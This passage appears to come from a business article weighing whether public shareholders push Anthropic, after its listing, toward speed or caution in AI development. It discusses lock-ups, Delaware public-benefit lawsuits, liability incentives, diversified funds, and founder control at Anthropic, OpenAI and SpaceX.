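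Investors will also have to wait years to learn whether the spending pays off, because much of the capacity Anthropic has reserved won't arrive until 2028 or later. The lock-up still keeps many owners from selling, and even a share price that stayed at $120 for months would show only that buyers expected the spending to pay off.

### Whether shareholders favour speed or caution

Shareholders could make AI development more dangerous by rewarding speed. A delay for safety tests reduces sales immediately, while its benefit might be preventing an accident that nobody could prove would have happened. Competitors could also use the delay to take customers.

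Anthropic's strategy adds to that pressure. Mowshowitz interprets the prospectus to mean that the company plans to use AI to speed up its own AI research and expects to lose to its rivals if that fails. He also concluded that Anthropic would slow down only if the rest of the industry did too. Anthropic held these views before it had public shareholders, so the listing can't have caused them.

There is little sign that investors paid less for Anthropic because of its public benefit status, though Axios suggested in June that some might. The IPO valued Anthropic at about the same multiple of revenue as the private round in May, and the shares then rose. Either investors don't expect the company's public purpose to cost them much, or they think safety helps it win business customers.

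The argument that a listing encourages caution rests on disclosure, liability and the cost of accidents. If a serious incident took 5% off a company worth $1.6trn, shareholders would lose $80bn, far more than most regulators could fine it. Nolan reported that Anthropic also warned that employees who joined for its safety mission might leave if they thought the company had abandoned it. Investors who understand these risks have a financial reason to want the company to keep its promises.

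Public benefit status gives cautious shareholders one more tool. Under Delaware law, investors who together hold $2m of a listed public benefit corporation's shares can sue to make its directors balance profit against the public purpose. At $120 a share, that is fewer than 17,000 shares. But courts have very little experience with such cases, and directors have wide discretion in how they balance the two.

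Shareholders are an imperfect check on spending because they care about harm mainly when the company pays for it. If an AI system caused $100bn of damage and the company had to pay $5bn, a shareholder with no other investments would support spending at most $5bn to prevent it. Large pension and index funds, however, own shares in almost every big company, including those that would suffer the other $95bn of damage. These funds have the strongest financial reason to want caution, but founder control takes away their votes along with those of impatient speculators.

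Founder control also weakens Altman's argument that OpenAI can make safer decisions as a private company. Amodei and the other founders could hold back a model without shareholders being able to vote them out, and the trustees who choose most of the board wouldn't lose money if the shares fell. OpenAI could probably have listed with similar protection, though its share price would still have affected its staff and its next sale of shares.

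The effect of this protection depends on who has it. Mowshowitz thought Anthropic's trust looked more like a body for good corporate governance than one for AI safety, and the trust has yet to show that it would stop a profitable release. At SpaceX, the decision is Musk's. With 85% of the votes, he could outvote shareholders who wanted Grok's developers to slow down, just as he could outvote those who wanted them to spend less.
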